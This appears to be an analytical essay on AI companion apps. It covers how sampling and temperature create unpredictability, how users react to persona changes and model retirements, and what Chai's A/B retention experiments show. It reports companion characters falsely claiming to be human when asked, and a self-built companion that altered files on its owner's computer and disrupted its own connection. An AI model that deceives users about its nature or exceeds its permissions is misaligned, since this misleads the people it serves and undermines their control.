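# Commercial demand for unpredictable AI companions and its tension with reliability

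## What is an AI companion, and in what ways can it be unpredictable?

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that a firm offers mainly for company, friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. Most are phone apps. Replika gives each user one character to customise. On Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, users write characters and publish them for anyone to talk to. The platform had about 18 million characters when Kieserman, Mai and colleagues studied it in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). The firm's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names a buyer that will keep the service running if a bankruptcy court approves the sale. Other companions are robots, such as ElliQ, which reminds older adults to take medication, exercise and keep in touch with other people (Axios, *AI companions are filling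 the human connection gaps*).

The category of AI companions has no sharp boundary. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems whose primary purpose is a continuing relationship with the user. But people also grow attached to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and *AI Companions* (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The narrower definition suits a question about commerce, because a firm that sells companionship has to decide how surprising to make it.

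Such firms have a reason to avoid dull companions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Character.AI released an experimental model in May 2026 after users complained of repetitive conversations with the existing one. Kindroid advertises a companion that "can even reach out first" and "grows with you over time". Novelty, initiative and change are selling points, but they also complicate oversight, which means the testing, monitoring, investigation and correction of a system by its developer, a regulator or another responsible person. Each of these tasks is easier when the overseer can predict what the companion will do. Whether the developer's interest in variety conflicts with the overseer's need for predictability depends a good deal on what varies, and therefore on how the companion produces its replies.

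### How a companion produces a reply

An AI companion is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its persona is the character it presents, including its name, traits, values, manner and stated history, and is written as ordinary text outside the network. On Character.AI, according to Kieserman and colleagues, a creator must fill in a name and a greeting and may add a tagline, a description and a definition, and the platform feeds all of these fields to the model.

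Memory works in much the same way. Software around the model stores facts and summaries from earlier conversations. When the user writes, the software combines the persona text, some of the stored memories and the recent conversation into the context, which the model then processes. Fabes and colleagues stress that the network's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same for every user of a platform and that chatting changes only the stored files. They predict that two sessions with the same persona but different stored histories would feel to a user like two different companions, though they have not tested this. Messages that seem unprompted begin when a timer or other trigger outside the model fires and the software writes an instruction such as "generate a message checking in on the user".

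An invented companion makes the next step easier to follow. Dorota's persona file describes a night-shift baker in Gdańsk who is blunt, fond of bad puns and in mourning for a brother. Suppose that her reply so far reads "I saved you some" and that only three words can follow: "bread", "soup" and "gravel". The model gives each word a score, written z, and here the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

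p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which the developer or sometimes the user sets. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "bread" gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Dividing the scores by a smaller T widens the gaps between them, and a larger T narrows them.

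| Temperature | "bread" (score 2) | "soup" (score 1) | "gravel" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |

The software now draws a word at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The word joins the context and the calculation starts again, so if "gravel" comes up, the rest of the reply has to fit with it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of only twenty tokens has up to about 10^94 possible versions (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). A developer can remove the randomness by having the software take the top-scoring token every time, which makes the output repeatable under fixed conditions but also tends to make it repetitive. Developers also commonly have the software discard the least likely tokens before drawing.

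Some platforms let users set the temperature themselves. *Understanding Temperature*, a guide from the character-chat site JanitorAI, suggests starting at 0.6 and perhaps staying below 1.0. It says low settings keep characters consistent but can make them feel robotic, while high settings bring surprises along with forgotten details and broken plots. The guide's illustration, which uses made-up numbers, is slightly misleading. In it, the most likely place for a cat to sit changes from a mat to warm laundry to a DJ turntable as the temperature rises. In fact, the word with the highest score remains the most likely at any temperature, and raising the temperature only brings the other words' probabilities closer to it.

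### Surprise, and whose expectation it measures

Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the event's probability. An event that is certain to happen carries zero bits. At temperature T = 1, "bread" carries 0.6 bits and "gravel" 3.5. The average surprise in Dorota's next word rises with temperature, from 0.64 bits at T = 0.5 to 1.20 at T = 1 and 1.39 at T = 1.5, which might suggest that temperature controls how surprising users will find her.

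The surprise calculated from a model's probabilities can easily differ from the user's surprise, because those are probabilities of strings of words, not the user's expectations of a friend. Measured surprise adds up over a sentence, so a twenty-word reply in which every word had an even chance carries 20 bits, odds of about one in a million, yet it may only reword yesterday's good-morning message. In the opposite and worse case, someone at the company rewrites the companion Dorota's file overnight so that she is ending the friendship. The model may then give her farewell a probability close to one, so the measured surprise is close to zero even though the user is stunned.

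Psychologists of reading have run into the same difficulty. They use surprisal, −log p, to predict how hard a reader finds each word. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) states the theory in terms of p_human, the reader's own expectation, which researchers have to approximate with a language model. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that different models give substantially different estimates and that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) argues that for practically any pattern of reading difficulty there is a language model whose surprisal fits it, so the theory predicts nothing until someone independently justifies the choice of model.

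Next-word probability measures how predictable single words are. After six months, a user also has expectations about Dorota's behavior, such as whether she will remember his sister's name, and next-word probability is a poor guide to those. A firm that wants to know whether its companion surprises people has to ask them or watch what they do.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

An AI companion can be unpredictable in at least three ways, and much of the apparent conflict between makers and overseers comes from treating them as the same.

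Surface variation is unexpected wording, jokes, topics or initiatives from a persona that stays the same. The user can't predict the reply, but it fits the companion's character, as when the user complains about a parking fine and Dorota replies with a limerick about traffic wardens and yeast.

Character change is a change in the persona's traits, values, memories or relation to the user. A month later, Dorota's replies gush, address the user as "darling" and describe her as an only child. Each sentence may be ordinary, but the persona no longer seems like the one the user knew. An unplanned change of this kind that develops over a long conversation or many sessions is called persona drift, and researchers have tried to measure it.

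A boundary failure occurs when a companion breaks a limit it should always keep, such as a safety rule. For example, if Dorota's developer forbids characters from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks, Dorota would break that rule by telling such a user that she is human.

Real companions do give such replies. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes exchanges from November 2026 in which she put the question to characters on Character.AI. One answered that she was, though time travel could make a person feel otherworldly. An Oscar Wilde character declared himself "quite human" and asked for better champagne. Whether these count as boundary failures depends on the limit the developer has set and on whether a question to Oscar Wilde is sincere or part of the game, which is hard to tell from the text alone. But both answers are in character, as Dorota's is. A companion can therefore break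 a rule by staying faithful to its persona, so boundary failure is not simply an extreme form of character change.

The causes of unpredictability do not match its kinds one to one. Sampling mostly produces surface variation, but it can also cause a boundary failure when the limit exists only as an instruction in the context, because the reply that should follow the instruction is itself randomly sampled.

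A companion can misuse an accurate memory. Interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how companions should use what they have stored, include a case in which a role-play companion dropped a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. A companion's memory can also be inaccurate without anybody noticing. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects and found that the companion app Miru stores the model's own impressions of the user, which the user never confirmed. In another project, Ombre Brain, memories fade according to a scoring formula unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, so a companion could forget a user's brother.

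A model update changes the network that generates a character's replies, even if the persona file stays the same. PiunikaWeb reported that Character.AI's experimental model of May 2026 used less flowery language, but that users found it worse than older models at advancing a plot and still complained about how it portrayed complex emotions. Users could choose whether to switch to that model, but an update that a company imposes can change the manner of every character on a platform on the same day.

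Some changes are deliberate. Feng and colleagues describe a companion called pulse, whose character is meant to change on a schedule. It keeps records of itself, the user and their relationship, and its software prompts the model to revise any record unchanged for 30 days, with a stronger push towards growth after 90. Another companion, dylan-heartbeat, runs the model after a period of silence and sends the output to the user's phone unless it contains an explicit marker for taking no action.

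Finally, a companion can be unpredictable because it malfunctions. Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who had built her own companion. It altered files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, so she restricted it to read-only permissions.

As her repair suggests, whether code or a prompt enforces the limit matters more for boundary failures than any of these causes. Miru's program checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers an unprompted message, and the model cannot override the check. GAIA, a task assistant in the same sample, instructs the model to stop without notifying the user when a background run starts by mistake, but no code enforces the instruction. An unwanted message from Miru therefore means that the developer's check missed a case, while one from GAIA means that the model did not follow its prompt. One from dylan-heartbeat may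 mean that the program is working as its developer intended. A user cannot tell from the conversation which of these has happened. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it and had no access to commercial products, so how the large companion apps enforce their limits remains an open question.

An investigator needs more than the transcript to find out what caused a bad reply. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the same model, context, settings and random-number state will give the same output in the same computing environment, so in principle a reply can be reproduced despite random sampling. In a commercial service, those conditions rarely stay the same. If the stored memories have changed since the incident, a second attempt gives the model a different input. Unless the developer saved the context and the model version at the time, the investigator may be unable to tell whether sampling,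 memory or an update was the cause.

### Predictable is not the same as reliable

Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do. Reliability is how consistently the system does what its makers intend and stays within its limits. An AI companion that claims to be human every time a user asks is perfectly predictable on that point, but completely unreliable if its makers intended it to say it is an AI. A six-sided die is unpredictable but reliable, because nobody can tell what the next throw will be, but it always lands on a number from one to six.

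*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure of consistency for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent attempts the same task several times and is scored as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. Ten successes out of ten give 1, nine give 0.64 and five give 0. No successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, a scheme they drew from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They use "predictability" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is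 right.

They would also rather have a system whose failures people can anticipate than one whose failures are rare but come without warning. This seems right for an overseer, at least when the failures are similarly serious. A tester will find Dorota's invariable lie on the first morning, and the developer can fix it, but a lie that occurs once in several thousand conversations may reach many users before anyone reports it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall average for a related reason: an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey that builds on their scheme, adds two tests for systems that retain memory, as most companions do. These are recoverability, roughly whether people can restore the system after a failure, and governability, roughly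 whether they can keep it under control.

None of this requires a companion to repeat itself. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same path every time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and they let evaluators leave this kind of consistency out of the score. An evaluator could ask Dorota a few hundred times whether she is human, in different moods and at different points in a story, and score every answer but not her limericks.

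## Which surprises do users want, and which do they resent?

Users complain that their AI companions have become predictable, and also that they have changed. Both complaints make sense if users want a companion to say new things while keeping the same persona. Much of the evidence is consistent with this explanation, but some users also welcome changes in the persona itself, and it is harder to say what separates those changes from the ones they hate.

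### Where users look for surprise

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat predictability as a commercial problem in their short conference paper, *When Virtual Characters Surprise*. They assume that conversations with AI companions often become predictable over time, which makes it hard to keep users interested, and that surprise can renew that interest. To work out which replies surprise people, they used the interpersonal circumplex, which maps social behavior by warmth and dominance. They predicted that both warm and domineering replies would surprise users, and that the effect would depend on how much the companion had disclosed about its personality. Data from a Reddit forum about AI characters supported both predictions, and the effect was strongest when the companion had disclosed little.

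So the paper reports results as well as a theory, although Chen and colleagues call the dataset preliminary. The results explain surprise, but not whether users enjoy it or keep using the companion. A user may be both surprised and annoyed when a character suddenly starts giving orders. The finding about disclosure is plausible, though. If users can read in Dorota's public profile that she is blunt, a blunt order to go to bed won't surprise them, and a user who wrote her whole persona has even less to discover.

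*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from the romantic AI companion subreddit r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Some participants wrote instructions that set the companion's personality in advance. Others preferred to discover it over many conversations, and several reported that the companion had picked its own name. One respondent's companion went through more than one name until "he stabilized as his own self". Another random draw might have produced a different name, but these users valued not having chosen it themselves.

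Participants also valued initiative. They described companions that proposed role-play, invented shared rituals or disagreed with them, and a few counted being "called out" by the companion as a milestone. Some said the romance began when the companion suddenly called them "wife" or "husband".

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from the same subreddit between December 2024 and August 2025. One user planned to add randomness with a document that listed the companion's mood, health, sleep, hunger and recent reading. The companion would generate a random number for each before a chat, giving the user "a variation on her base personality". Another member advised having the companion describe its own style once, saving the description as its "voice DNA", and pasting it back in whenever the style drifts. The two wishes are compatible,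 because the random numbers change what sort of day the companion has had while the saved description preserves its personality. Posts about personalisation make up less than 5% of the sample and include both kinds of advice, so they do not show which wish is more common.

Sony advertises its robot dog Aibo, and Casio its small furry robot Moflin, as pets that develop their own personalities in response to how their owners treat them. This marketing suggests that both firms expect buyers to like some change in personality, at least when the owner's care appears to cause it. It is weaker evidence that buyers actually want such change.

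### What happened when companions changed

The clearest evidence of resentment comes from changes that companies imposed. In February 2023 Luka, Replika's maker, removed the app's erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some of them took it as a romantic rejection. *The fragility of AI companionship* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) reports that the outcry eventually forced the company to restore the feature.

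Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared that event with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. They classified 54,861 posts from subreddits about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based only on the wording of posts, and nobody assessed the writers clinically.

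The percentages describe posts, so they don't show that a quarter of Replika's users turned against it. Upsetting events also prompt people who normally stay silent to post. It is also unclear why the rise was steeper for Replika. Boles's explanation is that Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT does not, but Luka also removed a specific feature without warning, while OpenAI had advertised its new model in advance. Two events are too few to separate the effects of the product, the type of change and the advance notice.

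A follow-up study by the same researchers, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), makes it less likely that "loss" is just a dramatic word for annoyance. The researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and to imagine losing other things they were fond of, including an app, a brand, a game character, a voice assistant, a car and a pet. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the rest. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet ranked higher. People are not always good at predicting their own grief, but the difference between their answers about disappointment and mourning is still informative.

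The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best-documented case. OpenAI made the model unavailable to most users when it launched GPT-5, restored it as an option within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many of the users who protested used ChatGPT as a companion. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of their companion, Rui, that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". For this user, a persona file could not have recreated Rui on another model.

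Among other things, users missed GPT-4o's ability to surprise them. In some of the posts Lai collected, users called GPT-5 less creative, and interviewees told Lee and colleagues that it lacked GPT-4o's humor and spontaneity. An update can therefore disappoint users both by changing the character and by making it duller.

Some of Lee and colleagues' respondents liked the change. One found GPT-5 "not overblown which is far better", and another was glad that the companion had stopped flattering so mindlessly. (OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.) The mood on the subreddit as a whole seems to have soured slowly. Lee and colleagues scored the positivity of each day's posts, and the average had been rising by 0.00017 a day before GPT-5 and fell by 0.00033 a day afterwards, with only a small immediate jump. These slopes are slight and may partly reflect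 how the posts were gathered. The researchers began with the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, so the later months may contain more ordinary posts than the earlier ones. A third of the discussion concerned model changes and ways of coping with them, which is stronger evidence that updates mattered to this community.

Zhang and Xie's interviews show the same resentment on a smaller scale. They spoke to 25 Chinese-speaking users aged 21 to 34, recruited mostly through the social media platform RedNote. One had created a shy, introverted male friend on the Chinese app Xingye for a platonic friendship, but its tone grew more and more flirtatious. She attributed this to changes in the platform's policy and complained that her character was "getting homogenized". Another had told a Character.AI friend that its leg was injured and it could not walk. The character later forgot the injury,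 which the user said "pulls me right out of the moment".

### An unexpected act or an unexpected person

A study of fiction writers offers a way to sort these cases. In *TombWriter*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) conclude that writers welcomed unexpected choices in how a character acts but disliked unexpected changes in who the character is. They built a writing tool in which a language model plays out a scene one dramatic action at a time, based on each character's traits, goals and memories. Five experienced writers used it on their own stories for three days and then gave interviews. One gave the example of a sassy "tsundere", a stock character in Japanese comics and animation who is prickly outside and soft underneath. The writer would be frustrated if she suddenly turned vulnerable and cried, but would welcome a hilarious insult that they had not seen coming.

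This is close to the distinction between surface variation and character change, and it fits several of the companion cases well. The random numbers for sleep and hunger are surface variation, because they make the same woman act in new ways. The shy friend who began to flirt had become a different person. Forgetting the injury was also a character change, because the injury was part of the character's history.

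The writers were also unhappy with characters that stayed too consistent. Two of them complained that the model typecast their characters, always portraying a trait in the expected way where a human author would sometimes subvert it. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that the mechanisms that prevent unwanted surprises may also prevent a character from developing. A companion could be boring for the same reason if its software holds it tightly to a list of personality traits.

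But these people were writing fiction, which put them in a different position from companion users. All five regarded the model as a tool. The characters were addressing one another, so their insults were never aimed at the writer. And a writer who disliked an action could reject it and run the scene again. Many chat apps also let users regenerate a reply, but doing so can spoil the sense of a real relationship. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees used to refuse to correct or refresh the companion's responses because the relationship "would no longer be authentic". She later changed her mind, and found that she enjoyed the product more when she regarded it as an AI and not as a living being.

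A user may also read a companion's act as evidence about its character. Another interviewee was role-playing a date with her AI partner when someone of the opposite sex approached it in the story. The partner was delighted and chatted nonstop. By the writers' distinction this was an unexpected act, and a developer who compared the transcript with the persona file would have found no change of character, because her settings had been vague. She was still "really hurt", because she had assumed that a romantic partner would be loyal and now saw that hers was not who she thought. She asked the companion why it had said what it did, concluded that her prompt was at fault and began adjusting it.

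The distinction does not account as well for the changes that people like. A companion that suddenly says "wife" after months as a helpful assistant has changed its relationship to the user, which is a change of character by any reasonable definition. Yet the people who told Lee and colleagues about such moments treasured them.

### Growth and unwelcome change

These cases suggest that users may welcome a sudden change and resent a gradual one. "Wife" came without warning and was welcome, while the shy friend on Xingye gradually turned into a flirt and his creator gave him up.

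Some users welcome sudden intimacy and others resent it, so the degree of intimacy doesn't explain which surprises they want either. The user on Xingye disliked greater closeness. Another of Zhang and Xie's interviewees downloaded an "AI girlfriend" app, which announced after a few sentences that it was very attracted to them and wanted to take the next step. The interviewee took this as a push to subscribe. The interviewees who welcomed a sudden "husband" heard much the same words, but their history with the companion made the declaration seem to follow from the relationship, and no payment screen was in view.

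Whom the user holds responsible seems to matter more. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of five subreddits about AI companions, found that people tend to separate the companion from the infrastructure it runs on, and that their reaction to losing it depends partly on where they locate the change and who started it. Lee and colleagues' participants likewise described updates as outside forces that had "censored" or "lobotomized" the companion. People call a change growth when it seems to arise from the relationship, but they are more likely to say that someone has damaged or replaced their friend when it seems to come from the company. The creator of the shy character objected that she was "technically the only one with the right to change" its personality.

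Attribution cannot fully explain users' reactions, because the respondents who preferred GPT-5 had the same update imposed on them as everyone else and did not object. People may simply like improvements and dislike deterioration. A firm can therefore probably impose many changes without complaint if its users consider them improvements. But users who have each built a different companion on one model will not agree on what counts as better.

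If people resent the company's role, giving them a choice or a warning should help, but the evidence is mixed. Lai sorted the #keep4o posts by how strongly they described a loss of choice. Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts that mentioned no loss of choice or only hinted at one. Language of grief and betrayal was about equally common in the two groups, at 13% and 14%. The first group is tiny, and the comparison cannot establish cause. But it suggests that letting users keep an old model would reduce claims about rights without much easing the grief of people who had already lost a companion.

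Advance notice may soften users' sense of loss, but it does not make the replacement acceptable to them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which telling users in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those who were strongly attached. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), but users protested anyway. Three days before the retirement, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build a version of the model on their own computers, training it with the original's help.

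Wu also describes a less visible change. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and there may be good reasons for it. But for someone who uses ChatGPT as a companion, it means the character is most likely to change when they are upset.

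### A companion that grows distant

Suppose Dorota's replies shrink to three or four words in the week of the anniversary of her brother's death. She turns down a word game, and for the first time in six months she doesn't ask how the user's day went. Has she done something unexpected, or has her character changed?

In fiction, whether users want a surprise would depend on whether the story had prepared for it. TombWriter records every change in a character, so someone who becomes distrustful in the third scene is still distrustful in the fifth unless something changes them again. A change that has a cause is part of the plot, and so is the moment when a tsundere shows her softer side, as she is eventually supposed to. The writer who objected to her tears presumably did so because nothing in the story had led up to them. The cause of Dorota's change has been in her persona file from the start.

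Some people choose characters for this kind of drama. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Hirth and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI subreddit and describes users as both performers and directors, who act in a scene while shaping it. It notes earlier research in which the platform's characters ranged from intimate to distant and from friendly to toxic. A user who wants Dorota to be cold and grieving gets what they wanted when she goes quiet.

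If the user did not ask for such a scene, the developer may have scheduled the withdrawal as a plot twist, or an update that shortened every character's replies may have coincided with the anniversary. The transcript could be identical to one from a scene the user requested, but a user who didn't request it may well feel rejected. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who wrote of a difficult day when "My AI husband rejected me for the first time".

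The writers' distinction doesn't help here, because we can't tell from the text whether Dorota has changed. It seems more useful to ask what the user has agreed to, and whether they can step outside the story and get a straight answer. If Dorota's user can write "is this part of the story?" and receive a true reply, even a long silence can be a surprise within a stable relationship. If the model has no record of why the replies became short, it may invent a reason and leave the user worse informed than before. This is a reason to make companions distant only with users who ask for it. A firm that does so unasked is experimenting on people who may have come to the app because others had withdrawn from them.

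### How much this says about the market

These studies are good evidence that certain preferences exist, but not of how common they are. All five writers in Andersson and Elmqvist's study agreed that surprise should be consistent with intention. If they had been drawn at random from all writers, this would establish, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 55% of writers agree, since 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05. But they were recruited from online creative communities, so the result doesn't establish even that. The interview studies have the same limitation, which the researchers don't deny. Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses and kept 43 after removing spam and low-quality answers, which was sensible but left a small group of committed users.

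Larger collections of posts do not solve the problem. Wu gathered 61,846 posts over eight months, but every one carries a hashtag that means "keep GPT-4o", which people who were glad to see the model go had little reason to use. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used the top-ranked posts from a community that exists to support these relationships, where upvotes are likely to favor moving posts over mundane ones. De Freitas expects Reddit's users to react more strongly than the average person.

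When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which points in the opposite direction. That figure is also biased. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and most people never change a default, so the figure misses anyone who would have preferred the model but did not look for it. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people, which would be a decent business for a companion app despite being a negligible share of OpenAI's users.

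Most of the evidence also comes from people who made a companion out of a general assistant, and they may differ from people who download an app because it offers a companion character. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' sample, 36.7% of posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, though users of those two apps may gather elsewhere. Seventeen of Zhang and Xie's 25 interviewees used ChatGPT.

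For the commercial question, the most important bias in forum evidence is probably in who complains. Users who find a companion dull can stop opening the app without posting about why, while those whose companion suddenly seems like a different person have a loss to describe and a community that wants to hear about it. Forums are therefore likely to exaggerate resentment of change relative to boredom. Resentment also doesn't always lead to lost customers. Lee and colleagues found that disruptions rarely ended a relationship, because people wrote new instructions or moved the companion to another platform, though the original firm may have lost a subscriber when they moved. Finding out whether boredom or change drives away more users requires varying the companion's behavior and counting how many users return.

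## Does variety keep users coming back?

Chai is a companion app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Its maker, Chai Research, has published A/B tests in which it gave randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the chatbot and counted how many returned. In the two papers relevant to variety, the version that kept more users relied on random sampling, but neither paper was designed to test whether people came back for the variety.

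### How firms count returning users

Day-k retention is the share of new users who use a product on the kth day after joining:

R(k) = S(k)/N

N is the number of people who joined, and S(k) is the number of them who use the app on day k. Someone who skips day 30 and comes back on day 31 does not count towards R(30), so the measure understates how many people still use the app occasionally.

Retention usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A power law describes this shape:

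R(k) = R(1) × k^b

Suppose 40% of the people who try a companion app open it on day 1, and the exponent b is −0.5. Retention is then 40%/√7, or about 15%, on day 7 and 40%/√30, or about 7%, on day 30. It halves every time the number of days quadruples.

A small change in the exponent makes a considerable difference by the end of the month. With b = −0.42, retention on day 2 is 30% instead of 28%, which a firm could easily overlook, but on day 30 it is 9.6% instead of 7.3%, or nearly a third more users. Firms usually report such differences as relative changes, so "a 30% increase in retention" here means going from 7.3% to about 9.5%, not to 37%.

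### Choosing the best of several replies

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. For each user message, the software sampled several replies, usually four. A reward model, a second model trained to score replies, then rated them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

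The researchers trained the reward model on 50 million partial conversations and judged each reply by what the user did next, so they did not need people to grade replies. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user sent more messages. In another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply.

In short tests, most lasting about twelve hours, this method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. To measure retention, the researchers assigned each new user to one version of the chatbot for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

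| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The 70% increase in conversation length and the 30% increase in retention come from different tests, although the paper's abstract presents the first as leading to the second. The chatbot that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. In the retention test, the version with the longest conversations had the lowest retention of the three. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be due to chance. Conversation length therefore seems to be a poor proxy for retention. A companion could prolong a chat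 by ending every reply with a question and still give the user no reason to return.

The implications for variety are less clear. Sampling gave the reward model several replies to choose from, and conversations were about 14% longer with 16 candidates than with four. But selection also removes variation, because users never see the replies that score badly. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the replies users saw became more or less varied.

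Some of their results suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than producing brilliant ones. Training the reward model to avoid replies that users would reject did more for retention than training it to keep them talking. The researchers also trained reward models on star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies. A model trained to favor replies with four stars, the maximum, lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%. If this holds for other companions, Dorota's developer would gain more by removing her worst replies than by making her best ones more surprising, which supports reliability more than unpredictability.

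The published paper still has "X%" where one of its results should be. Irvine and colleagues also infer from their graph that retention decays exponentially, although a power law fits the graph better. The reward models' advantage grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, roughly as it would if retention followed two power laws with slightly different exponents. With two exponential curves, the relative advantage would have grown at an increasing rate. These problems don't undermine the main comparison, which used random assignment and fairly large groups.

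The researchers also planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model alternately on users' latest conversations, a cycle much like the one Meta later called CharacterFlywheel.

### A different model for each reply

The second paper comes closer to the question of variety. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, combined three fairly small models: Pygmalion and Chai's own model, with 6 billion parameters each, and Vicuna, with 13 billion. Their algorithm, which they call Blended, has four steps:

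1. The user sends a message.
2. The software picks one of the three models at random, each with a probability of one third.
3. That model reads the conversation so far, including the replies that the other models wrote, and generates the next reply.
4. The user answers, and the software picks again.

If Dorota ran on this system, Pygmalion might write her complaint about a late flour delivery, and Vicuna might write her next message. Vicuna would probably stay consistent with the complaint, which would be part of its context, so the user would see one character throughout.

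Lu and colleagues report that the mixture had higher engagement and retention than any of its components and than GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI. Only one small model runs for each reply, so a reply took about a twentieth of the computation that GPT-3.5 needed.

"Engagement" here means the share of a group that is active at a given time. People who have left the app stay in the group and count as inactive. A version can therefore score well because more people return, because those who return stay longer, or for both reasons.

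### Was it the variety?

There is one good reason to think variety contributed to the result. If each reply pleased or annoyed users independently of the others, a random mixture of three models should do about as well as the average of the three. This mixture did better than the best of them, so combining the models seems to have added something that no single model provided.

Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' different strengths, which they think produce "more captivating and diverse responses". That is plausible, but they report no measure of diversity, and other explanations fit the same result. Small language models tend to repeat their own phrases, and switching models could stop this. In that case, users were responding to the reduced repetition and might not want any more variety than that. One model may also have been good at moving a story forward while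 another was better at keeping its details consistent. Or people may keep writing because they can't tell when the next especially good reply will come, an effect known as variable reward.

The random choice of model adds very little unpredictability, measured in bits. When three models are equally likely to write the next reply, choosing among them at random makes that reply at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits more unpredictable than the average for the three models given the same conversation. By comparison, a reworded good-morning message can carry 20 bits. If users noticed a difference, it was probably in the style of the replies or the direction of the story. But the models differ in skill as well as style, so the experiment changed quality and variety together and cannot separate their effects.

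The win over GPT-3.5 is even harder to interpret. Chai had tuned each of the small models on conversations and filtered their replies with a reward model trained on its own users' behavior. The paper describes no such treatment for GPT-3.5, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's servers. Speed may also have mattered, since Irvine and colleagues had found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and by two seconds, 6%. If GPT-3.5 was slower to answer, some of its disadvantage came from the delay rather than the content of its replies.

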